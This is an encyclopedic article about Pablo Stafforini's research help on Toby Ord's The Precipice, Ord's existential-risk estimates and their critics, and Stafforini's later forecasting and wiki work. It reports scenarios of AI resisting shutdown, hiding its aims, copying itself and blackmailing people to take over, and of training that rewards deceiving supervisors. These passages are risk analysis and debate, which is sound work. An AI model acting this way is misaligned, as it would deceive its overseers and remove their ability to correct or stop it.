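# Pablo Stafforini's research assistance on Toby Ord's The Precipice

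## Stafforini's early work and his part in the book, to March 2020

Pablo Stafforini is a forecaster and long-standing member of the effective altruism movement who trained as a philosopher. He has directed Tlön, an organisation that translates writing on effective altruism and existential risk. He is credited with research assistance on *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's book about threats to humanity's whole future, which Bloomsbury published in the United Kingdom on 5 March 2020. The American edition followed on 24 March. Research assistance means work such as finding sources, checking facts and commenting on drafts, while the author remains responsible for the book's claims.

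### Ord's subject

By his own account, Ord came to existential risk slowly, after working on global poverty. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes his earlier work on the ethics of global health, which included advising the World Health Organization and the World Bank. He found that his money could do hundreds of times as much good for people in poverty as for him, and he pledged to give away at least a tenth of his earnings. He then founded Giving What We Can, a society for people willing to do the same. Its members have donated more than $300 million, according to *Dr Toby Ord*, his biography at Oxford's AI governance initiative (AIGI).

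Effective altruism grew out of this kind of comparison. Ord, who helped start the movement, describes its members as people who aspire to use "evidence and reason to do as much good as possible". In practice that means comparing how much good a sum of money or a career would do in different causes, and being ready to drop a cause one cares about if it would do much less good than others.

Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He calls the destruction itself an existential catastrophe, which can take three forms: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. A disaster that killed most people would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt, but a stable tyranny could count even if it killed hardly anyone. Researchers applying the definition therefore have to consider recovery as well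 as deaths, and there is far less evidence about recovery.

The book's title is Ord's name for the present period, which he dates from the first atomic bomb explosion, the Trinity test of 1945. He thinks humanity then gained the power to destroy itself without the wisdom to avoid doing so. He expects the period to last a few centuries at most, because people will either reduce the risk or succumb to it.

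The EA Forum entry on *The Precipice* gives two reasons not to treat the book as a statement of longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. First, Ord holds that the immediate effects of a catastrophe already make a strong moral case for preventing one, so a reader can reject longtermism and still accept his conclusion. Second, a longtermist might find ways of shaping the distant future other than preventing catastrophes. Someone could likewise help Ord with the book, and believe in it, without being a longtermist.

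### From Oxford to *Doing Good Better*

In a 2020 interview with Jungwon about his forecasting, Stafforini said that as a student at Oxford more than ten years earlier, he had met Ord and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement. He had stayed involved in the movement since then. He worked for several years at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of its central organisations, and helped MacAskill with a book, *Doing Good Better*.

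Stafforini had known Ord for about a decade when *The Precipice* came out, and their acquaintance began before either had written much on existential risk for the general public. That makes it unsurprising that Ord would turn to him for help with the book, but it doesn't show when he did.

Stafforini's help to MacAskill is better documented. By his own account on his home page, he was MacAskill's research assistant and "was responsible for much of the background research" for *Doing Good Better*. The book came out in August 2015. A University of Oxford news item that month, *Charity donors should behave more like consumers or scientists, says Oxford philosopher* (2015), summarised MacAskill's advice that donors should set emotion aside and look at results.

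While MacAskill was still writing his book, Stafforini told another user on the effective altruism movement's forum that MacAskill was thinking hard about how to make the ideas appeal to a wider audience without losing precision or accuracy. He said one method was to make them more personal, so the book would feature interviews with prominent effective altruists and leading researchers. Ord later faced much the same problem. He says in his introduction that he was "ruthless" in cutting jargon and defensive qualifications from the main text, and that he moved the technical detail into endnotes and appendices. This similarity is no reason to assume that Stafforini did the same job on both books.

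### Causes, numbers and Paul Christiano

Some of Stafforini's early work was his own, including an interview with Paul Christiano that he published on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2014. *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization* (Stafforini, 2014) introduces Christiano as a graduate student in computer science at Berkeley who studied algorithms and quantum computing. Outside his academic work Christiano wrote for effective altruists, mostly about the far future. He was also a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, and an adviser to 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice.

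The interview was about cause prioritisation, which means comparing problem areas such as global health, animal welfare and pandemic risk. This comes before choosing a charity and is harder, because the areas have no common unit of success. *The Precipice* is partly a work of cause prioritisation, since Ord argues that existential risk deserves far more attention than it gets. Stafforini was therefore working on one of the book's underlying questions six years before it was published, in conversation with someone who already had some involvement in AI safety.

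He also used Christiano's arguments in his own forum discussions, including one about whether a donor should give now or wait. The case for waiting is that better opportunities may turn up, but in a passage Stafforini quoted, Christiano replied that they turn up mainly because people look for them. A single donor who waits can benefit from other people's searching, but if everyone in a movement waits, the movement learns nothing. Christiano thought that the movement learned little from most donations, and that a small set of activities, including much of the charity evaluator GiveWell's work, produced most of the learning. He advised funding those activities now and delaying other donations.

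Another exchange was about whether very large donors can do disproportionately more good. Suppose a billion dollars did 5,000 times as much good as a million. A donor with one million could then take a fair bet with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a billion, and the expected good would be five times what the million would have done directly. Stafforini quoted with approval Christiano's argument that the availability of such bets rules out increasing returns to money for anyone who cares only about expected results. The argument works only if someone is willing to offer fair odds and the donor is indifferent to a 99.9 per cent chance of achieving nothing.

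The same forum account has an example of Stafforini checking somebody else's figures. An essayist had estimated the cost of raising a child at £150,000 to £200,000. Stafforini objected that the annual figure left out the time value of money (a pound spent today costs more than a pound spent in twenty years, because the first could have earned interest) and also left out the income that parents forgo. To spread a present cost *PV* over *n* years at interest rate *r*, the standard formula for the yearly payment is

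*A = PV × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)*.

He took the midpoint, £175,000, halved it for one parent, and used a rate of 5 per cent over fifty years. The formula gives roughly £4,800 a year; Stafforini, using an online calculator, reported about £4,700. He then added an estimate of £225,000 for forgone income, taken from the writer Brian Tomasik, which brought the figure to about £11,000.

Another commenter pointed out that parents do not pay the whole sum in the first year. Stafforini agreed that if the £175,000 was the total of payments over twenty years, and not a present value, the cost per parent dropped to £3,000 before forgone income. This is correct, since £4,375 a year for twenty years is worth about £54,500 today, and that sum spread over fifty years comes to just under £3,000 a year. He also wrote that he had used Tomasik's number because he knew of no better one, and that anyone who thought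 it too high should substitute their own.

In this small episode about household budgets, he showed a habit of mind that suits research assistance, and he used a figure without vouching for it. The episode is too minor to support broad conclusions.

### Help with *The Precipice*

In his introduction to *The Precipice*, Ord writes that understanding the risks requires physics, biology, earth science and computer science, and that the rest of the argument requires history, anthropology, moral philosophy, economics, international relations and political science. Covering all of these fields properly "would be an impossible task for any individual", he writes, and he thanks dozens of leading researchers for their advice and scrutiny. Much of the material they scrutinised is in the endnotes and appendices. In a forum discussion after publication, one reader recalled Ord saying that these make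 up about half of the book.

Matthew van der Merwe is the only helper whose part in the book is clearly outlined in public. In *Toby Ord's 'The Precipice' is published!* (2020), he announced the book on the forum on 4 March and said he had been working on it with Ord for the past 18 months, which puts his start at around September 2018. He summarised all three parts of the book and answered readers' questions about the audiobook, including why it had no endnotes. When a reader noticed that much of the Wikipedia article on the book repeated his summary, he confirmed that he had authorised this. Giving What We Can published part of the announcement and introduced him as someone "who helped with the book".

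No comparable public account has come to light of which tasks Stafforini did for *The Precipice* or when he did them. In the 2020 interview he mentions *Doing Good Better* but not Ord's book, and his home page doesn't mention Ord's book either. His website has an entry for *The precipice* (2020), with an abstract and seven passages from the text, but nothing there about a role in making it.

It would probably be a mistake to read much into that.

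## The book's risk estimates and the figure for unaligned AI

After discussing the risks individually, Ord estimates the chance that each will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
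| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic (human-caused) risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

These are credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, asked Ord how seriously people should take the total. He said he had used the table to "cordon off" his own subjective estimates from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book. He didn't think a few pages on each risk would compel a reader to accept his numbers. But because a "serious" risk might mean one in a million or one in ten, he felt it would be almost irresponsible to write a whole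 book on the subject without saying which he meant.

Even the asteroid figure involves some judgement. Astronomers put the chance of an impact by an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across at about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. For the next century they put it at no more than a hundredth of that, because they have tracked the known asteroids of that size. They know much less about comets, or about whether humanity would survive such an impact. Ord checks natural risk as a whole against how long humanity has survived. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries, and if the risk had been 1 per cent per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. Natural risk must therefore be far lower than that, but there is no such record for advanced AI.

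Ord says in the table's caption that the estimates should indicate the right order of magnitude, and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that means a range of about 3 to 30 per cent. He also dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come long before most of the deaths. If climate change passed a point of no return in 2090 and destroyed civilisation in 2300, the catastrophe would count towards this century's risk.

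### Combining the risks

If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is one minus the chance of escaping them all:

*P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)*.

For Ord's figures, leaving out the two smallest, this is

*1 − (0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999²) ≈ 0.178*,

or about 1 in 5.6. One in six is 16.7 per cent, so Ord's total is close to what his separate estimates imply, given how heavily he rounds. Independence is a simplification. If the same failures of government would make several of the catastrophes more likely, the risks overlap and the total is somewhat lower.

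The plain sum of the estimates is 19.0 per cent, of which AI accounts for 10 points, or 53 per cent. Without AI, the combined risk falls to 8.7 per cent. Varying the AI estimate alone by Ord's factor of three would move the combined risk from about 12 per cent to 36 per cent, so anyone who disagrees with him about AI will also disagree about the combined risk, whatever they think of the other risks.

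### How Ord reaches one in ten

In the book, Ord says that he starts, "very roughly", with the expert community's overall view that there is something like a one in two chance of AI that outperforms humans at almost every task within the century. In an extract published in Nautilus as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), he cites a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers, who on average gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. The survey asked some of them about occupations instead of tasks, and Ord acknowledges in an endnote that their date for a 50 per cent chance was 2138. The first answer implies rather more than a one in two chance by 2120 and the second slightly less, so Ord's figure is a fair reading of the survey's inconsistent results.

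He then asks what would happen if such AI arrived. In the interview he expressed this as a chance of survival, saying there was "only an 80% chance" that humanity would come through the transition in charge of its future. The chance of catastrophe given such AI is therefore one in five:

*P(catastrophe) = P(such AI) × P(catastrophe | such AI) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1*.

He begins his argument for the second step by observing that humans' mental abilities give them control over their own future, which chimpanzees and blackbirds lack. A system with greater abilities could take that control away. In 2020 the systems that looked most like a route to general intelligence learned by reinforcement, trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. Ord argues that nobody can write down human values as a reward function, and that nobody can yet infer them fully from people's behaviour. A very capable agent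 with a flawed reward function would have reason to resist being switched off, since it would collect no more reward after that. It would also have reason to acquire resources, and to hide both aims until people could no longer stop it.

In Ord's illustration of a takeover, which needs no robots, an AI system copies itself onto thousands of insecure computers, builds a network of millions more, steals money, and pays or blackmails people to act for it. Human criminals have already done all of these things online. In the extract, Ord is more cautious about the later steps, which lead from something like a criminal underworld to control of the world, and he calls the overall case "clearly speculative". He also does not claim that the result would be extinction. He told Wiblin and colleagues that an AI might keep humans alive because they were the most interesting thing within its reach, but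 that humanity would still have lost its future.

The one-in-five figure is harder to trace to evidence than the one-in-two figure. Half of the researchers in the 2016 survey put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome at 5 per cent or more. If Ord had used 5 per cent for the second step, his answer would have been 2.5 per cent. He relied more on the people trying to align AI with human values, who found it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. They know the problem best, but people often go into that work because they are already worried, so their pessimism is weaker evidence than it looks.

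Ord defends his estimate by arguing that the exact number matters less than critics suppose. In the book he considers a reader who puts the risk at one in 100, and says it doesn't take much evidence to move someone between that and his own figure of one in ten. Moving from one in 100 (odds of 1 to 99) to one in ten (1 to 9) requires evidence eleven times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. That isn't overwhelming evidence, but nobody has an agreed way to produce it. Ord adds that either probability would make AI a key global priority.

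He also describes one in ten as the average of a broad range. Someone who thinks a fully informed person would be equally likely to put the risk at 1 per cent or 19 per cent should estimate it at 10 per cent. New evidence could then change that estimate substantially.

### The response that Ord expects

Ord set his figures lower because he expects near misses and increasingly obvious signs of danger to make governments and researchers take AI and engineered pandemics more seriously. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his total risk estimate would be about one in three if humanity carried on mostly ignoring the risks. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which people will probably remove.

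Ord prefers the lower number as his main estimate because "business as usual" is hard to define. It could mean that spending on safety stays the same or keeps growing at its current rate. But this choice makes the table harder to use. A critic who thinks alignment is easy and one who thinks governments will respond well could both put the risk from AI at 2 per cent, but they would disagree about whether more safety work is needed.

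### The scope of "unaligned AI"

Ord uses "unaligned AI" to mean advanced AI whose goals conflict with human values. Michael Aird, then working with the research group Convergence Analysis, admired the book but could not tell how much the label covered. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, distinguishes AI that isn't trying to do what its operators want from AI that tries but makes a catastrophic mistake. An AI might also faithfully serve a malicious operator, or serve values that people profess but would reject on reflection. A system with no goals of its own might destabilise something else, such as nuclear deterrence.

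Ord mostly discusses an AI takeover, but he also mentions a slow slide into a future run by AI and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. His one in ten estimate might cover all three threats, or only a takeover. In the second case, the other dangers are either negligible or missing from his table, and if they are missing, his estimate of the total risk from AI should be higher than one in ten. Aird leaves the question open. The two-step calculation in the interview suggests an intermediate reading, because Ord describes the bad outcome as humanity losing control of its future. That describes a slow slide well, but it is a poor description of a dictator using obedient AI to rule forever.

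Aird also thought a factor of three was surprisingly narrow for a subject like this, where even the order of magnitude might be uncertain. One commenter replied that rounding to the nearest power of ten can put an estimate off by at most a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.2, so the caption just means that the order of magnitude is right. This explains the number three but not why Ord should be confident of the order of magnitude. Ord did write "could easily be", which leaves room for larger errors.

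The vaguest rows surprised Aird too. Ord's "other anthropogenic risks" are dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. He rates them together as 20 times as dangerous as nuclear war, and unforeseen risks as 33 times as dangerous.

### Lower estimates from Fodor and Garfinkel

James Fodor, who wrote a long critical review of the book in 2020, split the AI estimate into four steps. He agreed with Ord that AI able to outperform humans was about as likely as not within the century. He then gave a 10 per cent chance that it would gain the power to take over, 10 per cent that it would have a reason to, and 10 per cent that its dominance would be permanent or would end in extinction:

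*0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005*.

This is 1 in 2,000, or 200 times lower than Ord's estimate. The two estimates differ only in the probabilities they give to what happens after the AI arrives. Three equally likely steps would each need a probability of about 58 per cent to give Ord's one in five.

Fodor thinks an AI would have a low chance of gaining power because, he argues, intelligence isn't what made Hitler or Stalin powerful. They took over existing institutions and inspired loyalty and fear, which he thinks would be difficult for a machine without a body. On motive, he objects that Ord assumes an AI would maximise its reward, when people often settle for what is good enough. He also doubts that an AI's goals would stay fixed forever. He estimated the risk from engineered pandemics in the same way and got 2 in a million, compared with Ord's 1 in 30, but said readers shouldn't take either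 number very seriously.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with most of Fodor's argument about AI. He pointed out that an AI could deal with people through a laptop screen, as everybody was doing during the pandemic. If intelligence wasn't the ability that mattered, he said, Fodor should name the one that did and ask whether AI might become superhuman at that. Shah put his own numbers into Fodor's four steps and got about 1 per cent. But he expected many AI systems to exist at once, so he preferred to ask whether a large share of them might jointly take power. When he rearranged the steps to fit that question, he got about 8 per cent.

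Shah's two answers are a good reason to distrust the apparent rigour of this method. His result rose sevenfold when he changed the scenario, although his general opinion of AI stayed the same. Multiplying steps shows where people disagree, which Ord's single figure of 80 per cent doesn't, but each extra step also gives the author another chance to leave out a route to the same outcome. Fodor's strongest complaint may be about transparency. Ord says in the book that his probabilities draw on more than the evidence in its chapters, and readers can't check the rest.

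Also in 2020, Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 0.1 to 1 per cent. He said this was at the low end among people in his field but still more than enough to justify a lot of work. Ord's estimate for AI was the only figure in his table that Garfinkel meaningfully disagreed with. A questioner suggested a rule of thumb of about 10 per cent for people who accept the classic arguments for AI risk and 1 per cent for those who only expect AI to become very powerful. Garfinkel found those numbers reasonable but thought the classic arguments might support well over 10 per cent for someone who fully accepted them. He understood Ord's figure to come from weighing different views.

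If Garfinkel's range replaces the one in ten estimate for unaligned AI, the combined risk is still 9 to 10 per cent. With both of Fodor's estimates, it is 5.6 per cent, or about 1 in 18, and nearly all of that comes from the unforeseen and "other" risks. A reader who accepts all of Fodor's review would therefore still get a high total, unless they also reject the estimates for those remaining risks, which have the least argument behind them.

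### The optimizer's curse

In June 2026, the blogger titotal raised a more general objection in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* If someone estimates many quantities with some error and picks the largest estimate, that estimate is likely to be too high. The blogger built a simulation to see how badly this effect, called the optimizer's curse, might affect rankings of existential risks.

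The simulation draws 100 threats whose true probabilities follow a power law, with density proportional to *x*^−2 above a minimum of one in ten million. It multiplies each probability by a random error, 10^*N*, where *N* has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so an estimate is within a factor of 100 of the truth about 68 per cent of the time. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate of the top-ranked threat was a factor of about 60,000. With only ten threats, it was about 1,000. Uncertain threats also displaced better understood ones in the ranking, which matters for Ord's table, where AI is rated 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

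titotal admits that nobody can validate the model and that the power law is its weakest part. Earthquakes and terrorist attacks roughly follow power laws, but those laws compare large earthquakes with small ones, not earthquakes with AI. The starting assumptions are also very favourable to the conclusion. Under the default settings, the chance that a given threat has a true probability above 1 per cent is 1 in 100,000, so in 999 runs out of 1,000 not one of the hundred threats is that dangerous. Raising the minimum to one in 1,000 would cap any overestimate at 1,000 times, because no estimate can exceed 100 per cent.

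The warning still partly applies without the number. An estimator can avoid the curse by reducing each figure by the right amount to allow for error, but titotal found no sign that people who estimate existential risks do this. Ord describes his method as ordinary Bayesian reasoning, in which a person starts with a prior probability and revises it as evidence comes in, but he rejects starting from a very low prior and demanding proof. He thinks a reasonable person could start with anywhere from a 5 to a 95 per cent chance that humanity loses control to a more intelligent successor. The model's starting probability is far lower, and neither side has data that would settle which starting point is right.

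### Ord's later statements

In February 2024, *The Precipice Revisited* reviewed what had changed since Ord finished the book. Language models, which are not inherently agents, had replaced game-playing agents as the leading systems, so the book's takeover scenario no longer applied directly. Language models had also been trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong. This gave them plenty of information about human values, and the problem was now to ensure that they were guided by those values. However, Microsoft and Google had begun a commercial race that Ord feared would push laboratories into riskier releases. He was encouraged by new government interest, including the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which 28 countries and the European Union had signed.

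Ord called the overall picture for AI "mixed" and gave no new numbers. He had rounded his original estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none of the risks had changed that much. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen.

One of the reassuring changes may not have lasted. According to the episode summary for *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, a November 2025 interview, Ord said that reinforcement learning had since made language models pursue goals and even scheme. The summary is weak evidence of his exact view, but if it is accurate, the models had moved back towards the kind of agent that worried him in 2020.

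When Wiblin interviewed Ord again in July 2026, Ord's median date for transformative AI was 2038 (Wiblin 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). He defined transformative AI as AI capable of taking over the world and of at least doubling the speed of scientific progress. His 80 per cent interval ran from about three years away to more than a hundred. He called for a moratorium on superintelligence and noted that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths.

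These dates affect the first step of his 2020 calculation. With a median of 2038, the chance of such AI by 2120 is above one in two, and the long upper tail keeps it at or below about nine in ten. If the second step were still one in five, the product would be between about 10 and 18 per cent. Ord has not published that calculation, and his definition of the technology has changed, so the result can't be treated as his current estimate. In the interview, he listed taking in point estimates and discarding the error bars as a common mistake, and many people have read his table that way.

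### Whose estimates they are

No known source connects Stafforini with proposing or checking any of these figures. Ord calls them his own. Stafforini's website has an entry for the 2020 interview by Wiblin and colleagues. The entry's abstract, which is labelled as AI-generated, attributes the figures to Ord, but it describes the one in six as a chance of human extinction, which is narrower than what Ord estimated.

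## Stafforini's research, forecasting and publishing after the book

After *The Precipice* came out, Stafforini worked mostly with other people's claims. He found sources for them, wrote encyclopedia entries about them, summarised them in a newsletter and ran an organisation that translated them. In forecasting, by contrast, he had to commit to a number himself, though he often took it from other people.

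### Forecasting in 2020

In 2020 Stafforini ranked 14th on the leaderboard of Metaculus, a site where people publish probabilities for future events and score points for accuracy. He told Jungwon that he had become interested in forecasting after reading Philip Tetlock's *Superforecasting*, and had been active on Metaculus for about a year and a half. He enjoyed forecasting the way other people enjoy video games. He also thought the world would be much better if people predicted the future as rigorously as they explain the past.

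He compared his method to blitz chess. The day before the interview, he spent 52 minutes on about ten questions. With so little time, his main decision was how far to defer to the community forecast, which combines the predictions of the site's users. Quite often he deferred almost completely, because he couldn't do enough research to justify trusting his own opinion more.

Next he looked for a prior, a starting probability based on how often similar things have happened. He thought a couple of minutes of this could take a forecaster from having no clue to making a decent guess. One question was how many seats the Greens would win in the Australian Capital Territory's 2020 election. Stafforini knew nothing about Australian politics, so he looked up the party's 2016 vote, 10.3 per cent, and compared its popularity then with its popularity at the time of the forecast. He spread his probability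 over one to five seats. He also looked for opinion polls and for models that other users had posted in the comments. The comments were his main source of news, which he didn't otherwise follow.

For priors he relied constantly on Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose that something has happened on *s* out of *n* occasions, and that the forecaster started with no idea how often it happens, treating every frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that it will happen next time is then

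*P = (s + 1) / (n + 2)*.

A podcast that has come out on time eight weeks out of eight therefore has a 9 in 10 chance of coming out on time next week. Stafforini said he used the rule to estimate how many more times something would happen before it failed once. After *n* successes and no failures, the chance of at least *m* more successes in a row is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1), so the podcast has an even chance of at least nine more punctual weeks in a row. Nine is the median, but the average is infinite because the formula gives some probability to extremely long runs.

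He also used what the physicist J. Richard Gott calls the Copernican principle. If the present is a random moment in the life of something, that thing has an even chance of lasting at least as long again. For long unbroken runs, this gives almost the same answer as Laplace's rule.

Stafforini was describing ordinary forecasting questions, and these tools would help with only part of Ord's table. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 2,002 chance of natural extinction in the next one. Ord's figures for asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions add up to about 1 in 10,000, a fifth of that. For a technology that nobody has built yet, there are no past occasions to count, so *s* and *n* are both zero and the formula gives one half, which is just its starting assumption.

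Stafforini kept dated notes on his reasoning because he usually forgot why he had chosen a probability by the time he returned to the question. He considered these notes the most valuable part of his system. He reread them when a question was resolved, and if he had departed from the community forecast and been wrong, he might trust that kind of reasoning a little less in future. But he had no systematic way of reviewing his record and hadn't noticed any patterns in it. He had been using the system for only a month or two and had built it mainly to save time, so his ranking is evidence of his skill but not of the system's value.

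### The case for deferring

A commenter on the interview objected that deference might be reasonable for each forecaster but bad for the group, and compared it to a stock market in which everybody buys index funds. Index funds follow the market, so somebody else has to do the research that keeps prices sensible.

Stafforini thought the comparison pointed to a self-correcting mechanism. People defer only as long as they expect the community to be more reliable than they are, so if too much copying makes the community forecast worse, they will go back to thinking for themselves. He also argued that knowing when other people are more reliable is a core intellectual virtue, and that a forecasting site can test for it only if it allows deference. If the site's owners still wanted to discourage copying, he thought they should change the scoring instead of asking players to restrain themselves.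 They could subtract the average community prediction's score from each player's score, so that anyone who merely copied the prediction would get zero.

He suggested publishing two rankings, one with the community's contribution and one without. The first would measure people's credences, which take account of what others believe, and the second would measure their "impressions", or what they think on their own.

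His first argument depends on people finding out that the community forecast has got worse. They can do this for elections and podcasts, which produce results within months. On a question about existential catastrophe this century, a bad consensus could last for decades without anyone losing points. Ord's estimate for AI partly deferred to others, since he began with the expert community's view of when such AI might arrive. Distinguishing credences from impressions may be more useful for such questions than the scoring rule, because readers who know which is which can avoid counting the same opinion twice.

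### Credits in longtermist research

Stafforini also continued to help other researchers. The Global Priorities Institute was an Oxford centre where philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good with limited resources. In *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020) thank him for "invaluable assistance" in composing the October version. Aron Vallinder is the only other person named in that sentence, alongside the institute's advisory board and numerous colleagues. Stafforini is not among the nine research contributors or the five other contributors, whom the agenda lists separately.

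The agenda is a long set of research questions with reading lists. Its main subject is longtermism, which it defines more strongly than Ord does, as the view that today's actions differ in value mainly because of their very long-term effects. The acknowledgement doesn't specify the kind of help given, which could have been suggesting questions, finding references or commenting on drafts.

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, a paper on whether the present is the most important time in history, MacAskill (2020) thanks Stafforini for reminding him of a passage in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit wrote there that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. He made a similar claim in 2011, when he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", so he had held the view for at least 27 years.

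MacAskill also thanks Stafforini for a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan about civilisations that invent powerful technology and must then get through a "time of perils". MacAskill uses Sagan's phrase for the view that humanity is living through a period of unusually high extinction risk, and cites *The Precipice* as a detailed statement of that view.

But MacAskill argues against the hinge of history claim. He takes it to mean that a given amount of money or effort, spent directly, can do more expected good now than at any other time. If that is false, people who care about the long-term future may do better to invest. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, a sum grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries. MacAskill finds some strong reasons to think this century is unusually influential, but not strong enough to make the claim likely.

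Stafforini had therefore supplied two good quotations for a position that the paper rejects. In another note, MacAskill names eight people who particularly influenced the paper, including Ord but not Stafforini. The quotations are the clearest available example of Stafforini's research assistance after the book, and they show that a credit for such help reveals little about the helper's own opinions.

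### From encyclopedia to wiki

At the time of the forecasting interview, Stafforini was starting to create an encyclopedia of effective altruism. He had edited Wikipedia on and off for about 17 years, and he first spent a few months trying to add the movement's ideas there, but the results disappointed him. Wikipedia accepts only topics that meet its "notability" standard, and he thought that concepts such as the hinge of history would definitely fail it, although they were useful to people in the movement.

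In early 2021 the encyclopedia became part of the Effective Altruism Forum. *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum* credits the project to Stafforini's work and says that the EA Infrastructure Fund had given him a grant to write the first articles. He began with about 150 one-sentence entries for him and others to expand. Most entries would also serve as tags, so a reader who looked up a concept would find a short explanation and the forum posts about it. That April, Stafforini (2021) set out the rules for articles in *Style guide*, but he told newcomers not to worry about learning them first, because he preferred good content that needed reformatting to no content.

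Several earlier attempts at such a wiki had failed, and an anonymous commenter thought the organisers were underestimating what it would take to keep this one going. In a discussion thread headed *In-page search for pages to link to*, Stafforini agreed that the base rate of success was low. But he had treated the first grant as an experiment, and during it he had written more than he promised and enjoyed the work more than he expected. He gave "something like 65%" as the chance that he would either work on the wiki full-time for at least five more years or find a suitable replacement.

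This was the same method he used on Metaculus, starting from a base rate and adjusting it for evidence about the particular case, but here he was forecasting his own behaviour and had no community forecast to check against. The commenter replied that his motivation wasn't the main worry, because somebody else could take over the writing, and that the larger question was whether the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the forum, would keep paying for the upkeep. By the time the five years ended in early 2026, Stafforini had become the director of Tlön, so whether his forecast was right probably depends on whether a replacement took over. No record of one has come to light.

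His forum account, Pablo, shows 4,133 contributions to the wiki's topics and 1,240 comments. His statements in the wiki are harder to identify, because anyone with an EA Forum account can edit an article and a team of administrators reviews new articles. The fact that he started the project doesn't make its entries on *The Precipice*, existential risk and how to estimate that risk his own opinions.

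In November 2021, imp4rtial and Stafforini (2021) urged altruists to improve Wikipedia in *Wikipedia editing is important, tractable, and neglected*, advising them to choose articles with many readers, important subjects and influential audiences. This is consistent with Stafforini's decision to build a separate wiki. In the earlier discussion, he had said that full-time work on Wikipedia's coverage of effective altruism would be one of the most valuable things a suitable person could do, but that Wikipedia was not the best home for a complete encyclopedia of the subject.

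### *Future Matters*

In March 2022 Stafforini started a newsletter about longtermism and existential risk with Matthew van der Merwe, who had also helped Ord with *The Precipice*. Van der Merwe had worked on the book for two years as a researcher and project manager, according to 80,000 Hours, and then became a research assistant to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his own announcement of the book, he wrote that he had worked on it for 18 months. The difference may be work he did after publication.

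van der Merwe and Stafforini, in *Future Matters*, said that they would "curate and summarize" research and news each month and interview a prominent researcher. They also released audio versions of most of the writings they summarised.

In the September 2022 issue, published on the EA Forum, the editors reported new estimates from Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, who gave a 25 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The group attributed about four fifths of its total estimated AI risk to takeover, which implies a total of roughly 31 per cent, or three times Ord's figure. In their short summary, the editors neither endorsed the estimates nor compared them with Ord's.

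The editors also discussed *The Precipice* in an item about an argument by the philosopher David Thorstad. People who want to reduce existential risk often say both that the risk is high and that humanity's future could be enormously valuable. Thorstad pointed out that these claims are in tension. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, humanity could expect to survive only about five more centuries, so preventing one catastrophe would save much less than people imagine. To answer this serious challenge to the case for his priorities, Ord needs to assume that the risk will fall to almost nothing after a few dangerous centuries, and the editors noted that he believes this.

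Most of the issue's discussion of AI is in an interview with Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, about what the editors called her "rather worrying" report. Cotra imagines a company that trains an AI system to do a scientist's work on a computer. The system first learns to predict what will happen on the screen after each action. It then imitates human workers, and finally it tries tasks itself and receives rewards based on how well people think it has done. Whenever doing a good job differs from persuading the supervisors that it has, the training rewards persuasion.

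Cotra told the editors that this doesn't yet show extreme danger. Her argument about a takeover also depends on assuming that the company is racing its competitors, that it prepares only for ordinary safety failures, and that its method works well enough to automate science. In her scenario, the company then uses the system wherever it is useful, and people rapidly lose control. The editors drew this out by asking her to define her terms and to explain why training would push the system towards such behaviour. Their questions help readers see which assumption to reject if they disagree, though the argument is entirely Cotra's.

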